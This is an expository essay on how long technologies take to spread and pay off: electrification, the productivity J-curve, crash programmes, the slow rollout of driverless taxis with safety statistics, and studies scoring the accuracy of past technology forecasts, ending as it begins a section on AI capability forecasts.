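Electricity was one of several causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Manufacturers were also copying Henry Ford's assembly line, a separate invention that was easier to run with electric motors. David and Wright found that capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most. This is evidence that electricity mattered, but a correlation cannot separate its effect from those of other changes that modern factories adopted at the same time.

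Economists call electricity a general purpose technology, one that is used across the economy and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Ristuccia and Solomou use the history of electrification to challenge the theory that such technologies must bring a lasting rise in productivity. Even if they are right, the factories are still good evidence about how long benefits take to arrive. The first motors could replace steam engines immediately, but most of the benefit came only after factories had different machines, cheaper power and new buildings.

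### The productivity J-curve

Computers spread faster than electric motors, but their benefits were also slow to appear. Greenstein's *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* studied mainframes between 1968 and 1983 and found that the average computer in use was never more than six or seven years behind the best. Slow purchases of new machines therefore do not explain the delay. Companies may still have been working out how to use the computers they had.

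*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) suggests that the work of adopting a technology also distorts productivity statistics. A company that adopts a general purpose technology has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and develop new products. These are investments, because they cost money now and pay off later, but national accounts mostly do not count them as output. Measured productivity therefore falls while companies make these investments and rises when they pay off, tracing a J shape.

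Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It buys new software and has ten workers spend two years reorganising the business around it. After that, all 100 make goods again, and output per worker is 15% higher than before.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Goods made | Goods plus reorganisation, valued at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
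| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

A statistician who counts only goods will report that productivity fell by 10% in the first year and jumped by 28% in the third. Both figures are misleading. The workers were just as productive in the first year, but ten of them were producing something the statistician didn't count. The true gain in the third year was 15%, and the company had given up 20 units of goods to get it.

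The dip lasts longer across a whole economy because companies start at different times. Suppose a tenth of companies begin the same process each year. Average measured output falls from 100 to 99 in the first year and 98 in the second, then recovers to 99.5 in the third and 101 in the fourth. It does not reach 115 until the twelfth year, although each company takes only two years to reorganise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to the United States and found a large effect for software and a smaller one for computer hardware. They estimated that the true level of productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. They found that the same effect from investment in AI was small but growing in 2018.

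The theory is plausible but easy to misuse. A company that reorganises itself around a useless technology will also see its productivity fall, with no later rise. Low productivity after a wave of investment may therefore precede a boom or mean that the money was wasted. Telling which is happening early on would require evidence that the reorganised companies are doing better than the others.

### Wartime and pandemic speed

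Some technologies have gone from laboratory to use far faster than these averages. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms could split. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month, less than seven years after the discovery. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus, and that December Britain began giving the public a Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech.

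In both cases governments were willing to spend money on approaches that might fail in order to save time. Nobody knew the best way to make the explosive material for a bomb, so the American project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium as well as reactors for producing plutonium. In 2020 governments ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and manufacturers began producing doses during the trials. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally complete one at a time, and regulators began reviewing results before the trials had finished.

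Suppose engineers have three possible methods, each of which takes two years to try and has an even chance of working. If they try one at a time, they have a seven-in-eight chance of success within six years, and they can stop once a method works. If they try all three at once, they have the same chance within two years, but they always pay for all three. A private company would often prefer to save the money, while a government at war or facing a pandemic may not.

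Both projects also started with much of the science in place. Researchers had shown in 1990 that injecting messenger RNA, the molecule the Pfizer vaccine relies on, could make a mouse's muscles produce a chosen protein. The vaccine came about 30 years after that experiment, which is close to the median that Gross and colleagues found, and 11 months after the virus's genome was published. The 11-month figure is a fair measure of how fast companies can develop a vaccine with a method that is nearly ready, but it excludes the time it took to develop the method.

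Money and urgency help much less when the science is missing. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing within about two years. Forty years later, after large and sustained spending, there was still no approved vaccine. The atomic bomb and the Covid-19 vaccines are famous partly because they succeeded, so people who judge by them will overestimate what a crash programme can usually achieve.

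The two successes also required little of their users. One air force had to learn to drop the bomb, using a type of aircraft it already flew in large numbers. Most vaccine recipients only had to turn up for an injection, and health services already had nurses, syringes and records. Even so, by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with more than half of the world's population.

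Nuclear power took longer than the bomb, although both relied on the same discovery. Gross and colleagues date its invention to 1941 and its widespread use in France to 1980, a gap of 39 years. This was still fast for power generation, and the researcher Benjamin Sovacool cites French nuclear power as evidence that countries can change their energy supply quickly. Others have replied that most of his fast examples involved a ready substitute for an older technology, a technology already proven elsewhere or an obvious benefit to the user. Britain's gas-fired power stations fit this reply. They took only five years to go from market introduction to widespread use once European rules stopped restricting them, but companies in Japan and France had been buying large ones since 1970.

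The fast cases suggest that some of the delay is avoidable, but they do not refute the long averages. Governments can pay for several approaches at once, guarantee a buyer and change rules that slow adoption. With enough money, the United States could probably have replaced its steam-driven factories well before the 1920s. But in 1900 toolmakers had barely begun to design machines driven by individual motors, and few engineers had laid out a factory without shafts. A government that rushed the change might therefore have paid for thousands of new buildings arranged in the old way.

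## Why self-driving cars took so long to enter service

A taxi that can handle 99% of a journey by itself still needs a driver for the other 1%, so its owner saves no wages. American factories, by contrast, saved some money with electric motors long before they had buildings designed for the motors. By 1995 engineers had cars that could handle more than 90% of a long motorway journey, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

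### From the motorway to paid rides

In 1995 Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues at a university in Munich sent a Mercedes full of cameras and computers to Denmark and back. It reached 175 km/h and once drove 158 kilometres without help, but on average a human had to intervene every nine kilometres. The same year, a computer from Carnegie Mellon University steered a minivan 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while two researchers worked the pedals.

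DARPA, the US military's research agency, then offered prizes for vehicles with nobody aboard. In March 2004 the best entrant covered just over seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in November 2007 six finished a course through mock city traffic on a disused air base. Anyone who extrapolated from this progress would have expected driverless taxis soon.

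Google hired several of the leading contestants and started its own project in 2009. Its founders challenged the team to drive ten routes of 100 miles each without human intervention, which it did by 2010. The project later became a company called Waymo. In 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by American insurers.)

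Growth has since been faster. Waymo served 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and had 4,000 vehicles in October (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, passengers took about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

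Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis by early December. According to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, the most miles Tesla's robotaxis had driven in a week without a safety monitor aboard was 558,000 as of late October, while Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week as early as October 2025.

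These services are still a tiny part of road transport. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000.

### Four promises

| Date | Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | "You can count on one hand the number of years" until "ordinary people" could experience it | Selected members of the public rode with a safety driver from April 2017; driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
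| August 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle "in commercial operation in 2021" | Ford stopped funding its partner Argo AI in 2022, before launching such a service |
| March 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar | "Up to 20,000" Jaguars in the first two years of production, joining the service from 2020 | Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles of all types in October 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" the next year | Tesla began supervised rides with 10 to 12 cars in June 2025 and had about 1,300 in December 2026 |

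Brin's forecast was either slightly too cautious or much too optimistic, depending on what he meant by experiencing the technology. If a ride with a safety driver counts, the public got it about five months before his five years were up. If the car had to be driverless, it took eight years, an overrun of about 60%. Ford's promise is easier to judge because it was much more precise. Ford failed to keep it, and because the company gave up, there is no overrun to measure.

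Musk was mostly counting cars that customers already owned or would soon buy, and he expected a software update to turn them into taxis. His forecast therefore depended almost entirely on one capability being ready on time. If "next year" meant the end of 2020, even the supervised service took about 270% longer to launch than he forecast, and Tesla still has far fewer than a million robotaxis.

Because Waymo said "up to", its figure was a maximum rather than a commitment. The company now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, about five years later than under the Jaguar plan. According to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, it reportedly wants to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the October fleet in about ten weeks.

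All four promises came from companies with something to sell, and people remember them partly because they were bold, so we can't use them to estimate how wrong the average forecast was. They do show that the companies greatly underestimated the work that remained after their engineers had demonstrated that cars could drive themselves.

### Why a demonstration comes so much earlier

Suppose a self-driving car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. It has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-mile demonstration without one. The engineers can choose the road, the weather and the time of day, and if the car fails, they can fix the fault and try again. A taxi company has to accept passengers' routes and deal with whatever happens on them. Waymo's cars drive 3.9 million miles a week, so at the same error rate they would make about 3,900 serious mistakes in that time.

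Removing those mistakes is slow because many of them come from situations that are individually rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each occurs once in a million miles. A car will meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Over that distance they would never have encountered about 27% of the kinds. Even if the engineers had fixed every problem they saw, the cars would still have met an unfamiliar situation every 3,700 miles or so.

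A larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner. According to Kothari, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and one year to drive the next 10 million. But a company can't safely run a large fleet without drivers until its cars can handle most dangerous situations, and paying a driver for every car makes a large test fleet expensive.

The worst early accident happened in a situation that was not very unusual. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver was watching a video.

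Safety drivers are an imperfect remedy because watching a car that almost always drives well is monotonous. IIHS warns that people who supervise partly automated cars can lose attention and trust the technology too much. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo has argued that gradually improving such driver-assistance systems until they need no driver is a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since Tesla chose that approach. Tesla's recent driverless miles show that the approach can produce a service, although it took much longer than Musk predicted.

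Waymo's cars also still need human help. In the third quarter of 2026, its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles (320 km). Dickmanns's car needed help every nine kilometres, so the improvement is only about 36-fold, though city streets are much harder than motorways. The larger change is that a Waymo car can usually stop and wait for advice, whereas Dickmanns's car needed a driver ready to take over immediately. A driverless service can therefore tolerate many failures, provided very few are dangerous.

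### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Engineers also had to show that dangerous failures were rare enough. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how much test driving this would take, using the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a car has a fatal failure at an average rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is

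(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, we need enough miles that a car with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. With the government's 2024 estimate of 1.20 as the benchmark, the distance is 250 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google had only 55 cars at the time.

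The calculation also assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

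Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. Waymo would need 43 years to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without a bell curve.

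Proving that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver is much easier if the car is far safer. A car that causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers has only about a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail that test even though it is safer. A car that causes 95% fewer deaths has an 86% chance of passing.

Companies can also measure injuries, which are more common than deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would show that a car's injury rate is lower. A company could drive that far before launching a service, but it would have to assume that a car that injures fewer people also kills fewer. It needs hundreds of millions of miles for direct evidence about deaths, so in practice it has to start carrying passengers before it has that evidence. Opening in one city and expanding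 gradually limits the harm if the assumption is wrong.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The evidence on injuries now strongly favours Waymo. Waymo reports that its cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death over 271 million miles, 95% fewer than the 58 it would expect from average human drivers in the same areas. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less common.

IIHS independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, because companies have to report far more minor incidents than ordinary drivers do. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. By city, the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

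Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers requires counting crashes the same way for both. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Using crashed vehicles for Waymo and crashes for human drivers would make Waymo look twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both, and adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

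In many of the remaining crashes, another driver hits a Waymo from behind, and better software can prevent only some of these. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Human averages include drunk drivers and old cars, so they are a fairly easy standard to beat. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that compared its cars only with recent human-driven models, and its injury claims were still 90% lower. But the evidence comes from surface streets in cities with little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The evidence also doesn't apply to other companies, whose crash rates IIHS could not calculate because they had not published how far their cars drove.

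### Permits, accidents and cost

Regulation explains less of the delay than one might expect. Arizona's governor welcomed self-driving cars in 2015, and the state required little more than notice from companies. Waymo did not open its driverless service in Phoenix to the public until 2020, so the delay there was probably due to engineering rather than regulation. California was stricter. Waymo began giving the public free driverless rides in San Francisco in late 2022 but could not charge for them until August 2023. Permits still affect where companies expand. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions, and Waymo did not receive permission to serve Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026.

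Accidents did more damage to individual companies than to the industry. Uber suspended testing after Herzberg's death and sold its self-driving division in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, while Waymo kept expanding.

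Smaller setbacks can slow even the leader, Waymo. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. Its California rides fell from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, before reaching a record in September. Hubbard thinks the freeway pause contributed to the drop.

Cost matters more now that the cars work. If a robotaxi costs $100,000 and lasts 300,000 miles, the vehicle costs 33 cents a mile. In the third quarter of 2026, 48% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, which would raise that to 64 cents for every mile with a passenger, before electricity, cleaning, repairs and remote staff. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares, but Waymo's share of empty miles rose from 41% to 48% in one quarter, possibly because its fleet had grown faster than demand. Waymo is introducing a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, and had about 300 in service in August,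 according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

Each new city also requires preparation. Before launching in Germany, Waymo planned to map the streets and test its cars with specialist drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). These costs did little to delay the first service, since Google could afford a small fleet of expensive cars. They better explain why, six years later, Waymo had thousands of cars rather than hundreds of thousands.

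### Does the same barrier apply to other AI?

Driving is an unusually demanding test for AI because a mistake can kill someone within seconds, before anyone can check it. Many other tasks allow time to check and try again. If a program has a one-in-ten chance of writing a correct mathematical proof, and a computer can check each attempt, 44 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and the failures harm nobody. A car with the same success rate at crossing junctions would be useless, because it can't undo a crash and try again.

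Checking an AI system's work helps less when a person has to do it. Someone reviewing documents from a system that is nearly always right has much the same job as a safety driver, and may become just as inattentive. The reviewer has more time than the driver, but a careful review can take nearly as long as doing the work. The savings may then be small until the system is reliable enough to work unchecked, as with a taxi that needs a driver for 1% of the journey.

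The barrier could be even higher where mistakes are serious and harder to detect than car crashes. By the same formula, a hospital that wants 95% confidence that an AI system makes a dangerous error in fewer than one in 10,000 cases would need about 30,000 cases in a row without one. Someone would also have to check each case closely enough to find any such error, and a missed cancer might not become apparent for years.

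Self-driving cars could also make the barrier look higher than it usually is. Their mistakes can hurt pedestrians who never agreed to take part in a test, whereas a company that uses AI to draft its own reports is mostly harmed by its own mistakes. The company can start with work where errors matter little and keep people in charge of the rest. The barrier can vary even within one job. A programmer might let an AI system write a prototype without supervision, but check every line before it changes the software that handles customers' payments.

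## How dated technology forecasts have turned out

To learn whether technology forecasts are usually too optimistic, researchers need to check every item in whole lists of old forecasts, not just a few bold promises. Several have done so, and most found that fewer than half of the forecasts were right, but not all of the wrong ones were too optimistic.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

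In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 to 5, where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant it had not happened yet. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, Albright's threshold for counting a forecast as accurate.

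The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests that computers and communications were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

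The pass mark was fairly strict. If seven experts rated a forecast 2 and the eighth rated it 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. But even a generous scorer would have found far fewer successes than Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably didn't mean something weaker. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 more likely than that.

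The experts counted an innovation that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 as a success whether it arrived in 1970 or 1999, so this kind of scoring can show that a predicted date was too early but not that it was too late.

### Measuring errors in both directions

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) collected many kinds of technology forecasts and compared the predicted dates with the actual ones. They counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon, in either direction. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. This first sample contained 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

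In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, a member of the team, later applied the same rule to 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists how far each had come true.

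| Forecasts | Number scored | Test | Share right | Timing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000* (1967) | 100 | Eight experts' average rating | About 45% | Not measured |
| Technology, all horizons | 310 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | As often early as late |
| Technology, ten years or more ahead | 128 of the 435 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 37% | As often early as late, across all 435 |
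| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | Ten scientists' scores from 0 to 1 | Average score of 0.76 | Not measured |

The military forecasts look much better than the rest, mainly because the test was easier. Suppose somebody predicted in 1990 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and engineers finished it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would have given that forecast full marks, but it would have failed the 30% rule as too pessimistic, because the weapon had to appear between 2011 and 2029. They also accepted a single system that had passed its tests, in any technologically developed country, whether or not an army had bought it. They were measuring how well people predict invention and the first part of innovation, not diffusion.

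The scientists also gave partial credit, and they judged the forecasts about two years before the date in them. Kott and Perconti concluded that such forecasts are useful for managing long-term research, a conclusion that suited their employer, the Army Research Laboratory. Their comparison between fields is more reliable, because the same scientists used the same test throughout. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technologies scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

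The evidence on long horizons is less consistent. In the first study, accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, but Mullins found almost no difference between forecasts for ten years ahead (34% right), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%). Both studies used the 30% rule, which helps long forecasts by allowing an error of three years at a ten-year horizon and nine years at a 30-year one, so the rule can't explain why they disagree. The choice of documents probably matters more. In Mullins's sample, 68% of the forecasts from a NASA study of space technology were right, compared with less than 20% of those from a 1964 RAND study.

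### Why late arrivals are hard to count

Both studies found that forecasters were about as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early. If that is right, technology forecasts have no general bias towards optimism. But researchers can only calculate a timing error for an event that has happened, which was the case for 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical sample.

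Suppose a forecaster in 1970 predicts that ten inventions will arrive in 2000. Three arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005 and four still don't exist. The average error for the six that arrived is zero, although seven of the ten were late. An unbiased average would have to include the four missing inventions, and nobody knows yet how late they will be.

The same problem affects the most pessimistic group in Mullins's study, the expert panels. Only 19 of the events they predicted had happened, on average about six years earlier than forecast, and nearly all of these came from the RAND study. An event that RAND's experts predicted in 1964 for 2000 could have happened up to 36 years early, but it could be counted as at most 18 years late because Mullins was checking in 2018. Most of the panels' other predictions had not come true by then. The experts may have been too cautious about some technologies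 and much too hopeful about others.

Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that methods based on measured trends are best at predicting when. Mullins's figures support only the second conclusion. The predicted event happened for 52 of 78 trend forecasts but only 19 of 58 expert forecasts, so trend methods were also better at predicting whether something would happen. However, almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the result may reflect that report more than experts in general.

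### Right about what, wrong about when

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters often correctly predict what will exist but can't tell when. Branwen's main evidence is a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers expected much of what became ordinary in the following decades, including broadband and pocket-sized computers. Few of the people in the book grew rich from these ideas. They were typically a few years too early or too late, and somebody else built the successful product.

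An entrepreneur usually can't test whether the time is right for an idea without starting a company. A company that starts too early runs out of money before its product works well enough to sell, while a founder who waits for proof finds that a competitor already has the market. Optimists keep trying any attractive idea, so one of them will eventually try it at the right time, and the public will forget the others. Until then, the failures accumulate and look like evidence against the idea.

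Branwen's example of the videophone shows how misleading that evidence can be. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair could see one, but it failed to replace the ordinary telephone. It became a standard example of engineers misunderstanding their customers. People explained that nobody wanted to put on make-up before answering a call, which was persuasive but turned out to be false. In 2012 Branwen watched an aunt use her iPhone to video chat with her daughter. The early videophones had probably just not been good enough. Someone who said in 1964 that families would one day make video calls was right, but would have looked wrong for more than 40 years.

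People can use this argument to excuse almost any failed forecast. Someone who still believes in human hibernation can say that Kahn and Wiener were merely early, and without a final date nobody can prove otherwise. Most of the essay's examples are ideas that eventually worked, as are Babbage's engine and other famous late inventions, so they can't show what share of unfulfilled forecasts are merely early.

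Mullins's figures give a rough measure of how accurate the dates were. Of the 236 forecasts whose events happened, 152 (64%) had the date right to within the 30% rule or within the range the forecaster gave. That is better than Branwen's essay suggests, although the sample includes population forecasts, which may be easier to date. But this level of accuracy is of little use to an entrepreneur. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the rule allows any date within a 12-year period, and a company with enough money for three years could easily start and fail in that time.

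### Waiting for the last component

Branwen attributes much of the uncertainty to bottlenecks. Like a project whose tasks run in parallel, a product isn't ready until its slowest part is. A video call needs a camera, a screen, a fast connection and another person who has all three. An engineer who works on cameras may correctly forecast when a cheap one will be ready and still be far too early about video calls.

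Suppose a product needs two components, and each is equally likely to be ready in two years or in eight. The expected wait for each component is five years. Both are ready in two years in only one of the four equally likely combinations. In the other three, the product takes eight years, so its expected wait is (2 + 8 + 8 + 8) ÷ 4, or 6.5 years. Five years is an unbiased forecast for each component, but anyone who used it for the product would be a year and a half too early on average.

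The gap grows with the number of components. Suppose there are n of them, each equally likely to be ready at any time in the next ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all are ready by year t is (t/10)ⁿ, and adding up the chance that the product is still waiting gives

expected wait = ∫₀¹⁰ [1 − (t/10)ⁿ] dt = 10n/(n + 1).

The expected wait is five years with one component, seven and a half years with three, and nine years with nine. Adding components lengthens the wait less if they depend on the same thing. If cheaper chips improve the camera, the screen and the connection, all three may arrive at about the same time.

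The effect reverses when the components are alternatives. If any one of three methods would be enough, the product can be built once the first is ready, and the expected wait falls to 10/(n + 1) years, or two and a half years. A forecaster who follows a single method will name a date that is too late. This may be one reason the scored collections contain errors in both directions.

Sometimes all the components of a technology are available, but nobody builds it. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, said that somebody could have built its headset for about $500 in mid-2008, but "nobody was paying attention to that". Facebook bought the company in 2014 for more than $2 billion. If Luckey is right, forecasters who tracked screens and processors would have predicted good headsets several years too early.

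### Sceptics and futurists

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the hundred innovations, thinks the direction of the error depends on who is forecasting. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he gives his impression that informed people at any given time almost always greatly underestimate what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility much better but often expect things too soon. He thinks neither group is good at predicting which working inventions will sell or how they will change society. He based these views on reading histories and old predictions, which he acknowledged was no substitute for a systematic survey.

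If he is right, a collection that mixes cautious committees with enthusiastic futurists could show no average bias even though both groups are biased. The scored collections don't separate the two groups, so they neither confirm nor refute this.

Individual futurists have worse records than the collections. A critic who scored well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia gave Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Kurzweil's errors came largely from assuming that progress would keep accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

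The same critic found that some people inside technology companies did much better, including a programmer who got about half of his predictions right. But the critic chose the successful forecasters from memory, so the comparison can't show that insiders generally forecast better.

### Scoring the scorers

Kurzweil's admirers rate him much higher. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, for a total of 86%. The critic reached 7% using the list that Diamandis had cited, so most of the difference must come from how strictly the two men read the predictions.

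Vague wording can make a dated forecast hard to judge. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That could describe the early internet or a much later version, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Some predictions are worded so loosely that they seem to describe something that already existed. RAND's 1964 study expected the military to have a light, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed that they must have misunderstood the prediction.

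Mullins considered 761 forecasts specific enough to check but could verify only 435, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of records. Nobody knows whether the other 326 were more or less accurate, so leaving them out may have skewed the results.

A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. In the critic's scoring, the economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Mullins tried to allow for difficulty by calculating that a random guess would be right 21% of the time, assuming that any event was equally likely to happen at any point in a 59-year period. Muehlhauser, whose employer had paid for the study, was not convinced. The same rate can't suit both a forecast of human hibernation, which may never happen, and a forecast of a population figure that was almost certain to be reached.

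Most old forecasts are never scored, even imperfectly. Muehlhauser notes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that came true, while sceptics list a few that failed. There are enough predictions for either side to find examples. When one of his readers complained that futurists had missed the home computer and the web, another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 short story. A third pointed out that pulp magazines had printed so much science fiction that some story would fit almost any invention. In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov for the accuracy of predictions he had made 50 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had counted how many he got right.

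## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

For most of AI's history, the best-known forecasts gave dates that were far too early. In 2025 and 2026, most forecasters made the opposite mistake, and some capabilities arrived years or even decades before they expected.

### Ten years to a chess champion

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years instead of ten, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The theorem took at least 39 years. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though not everyone would call that result important.

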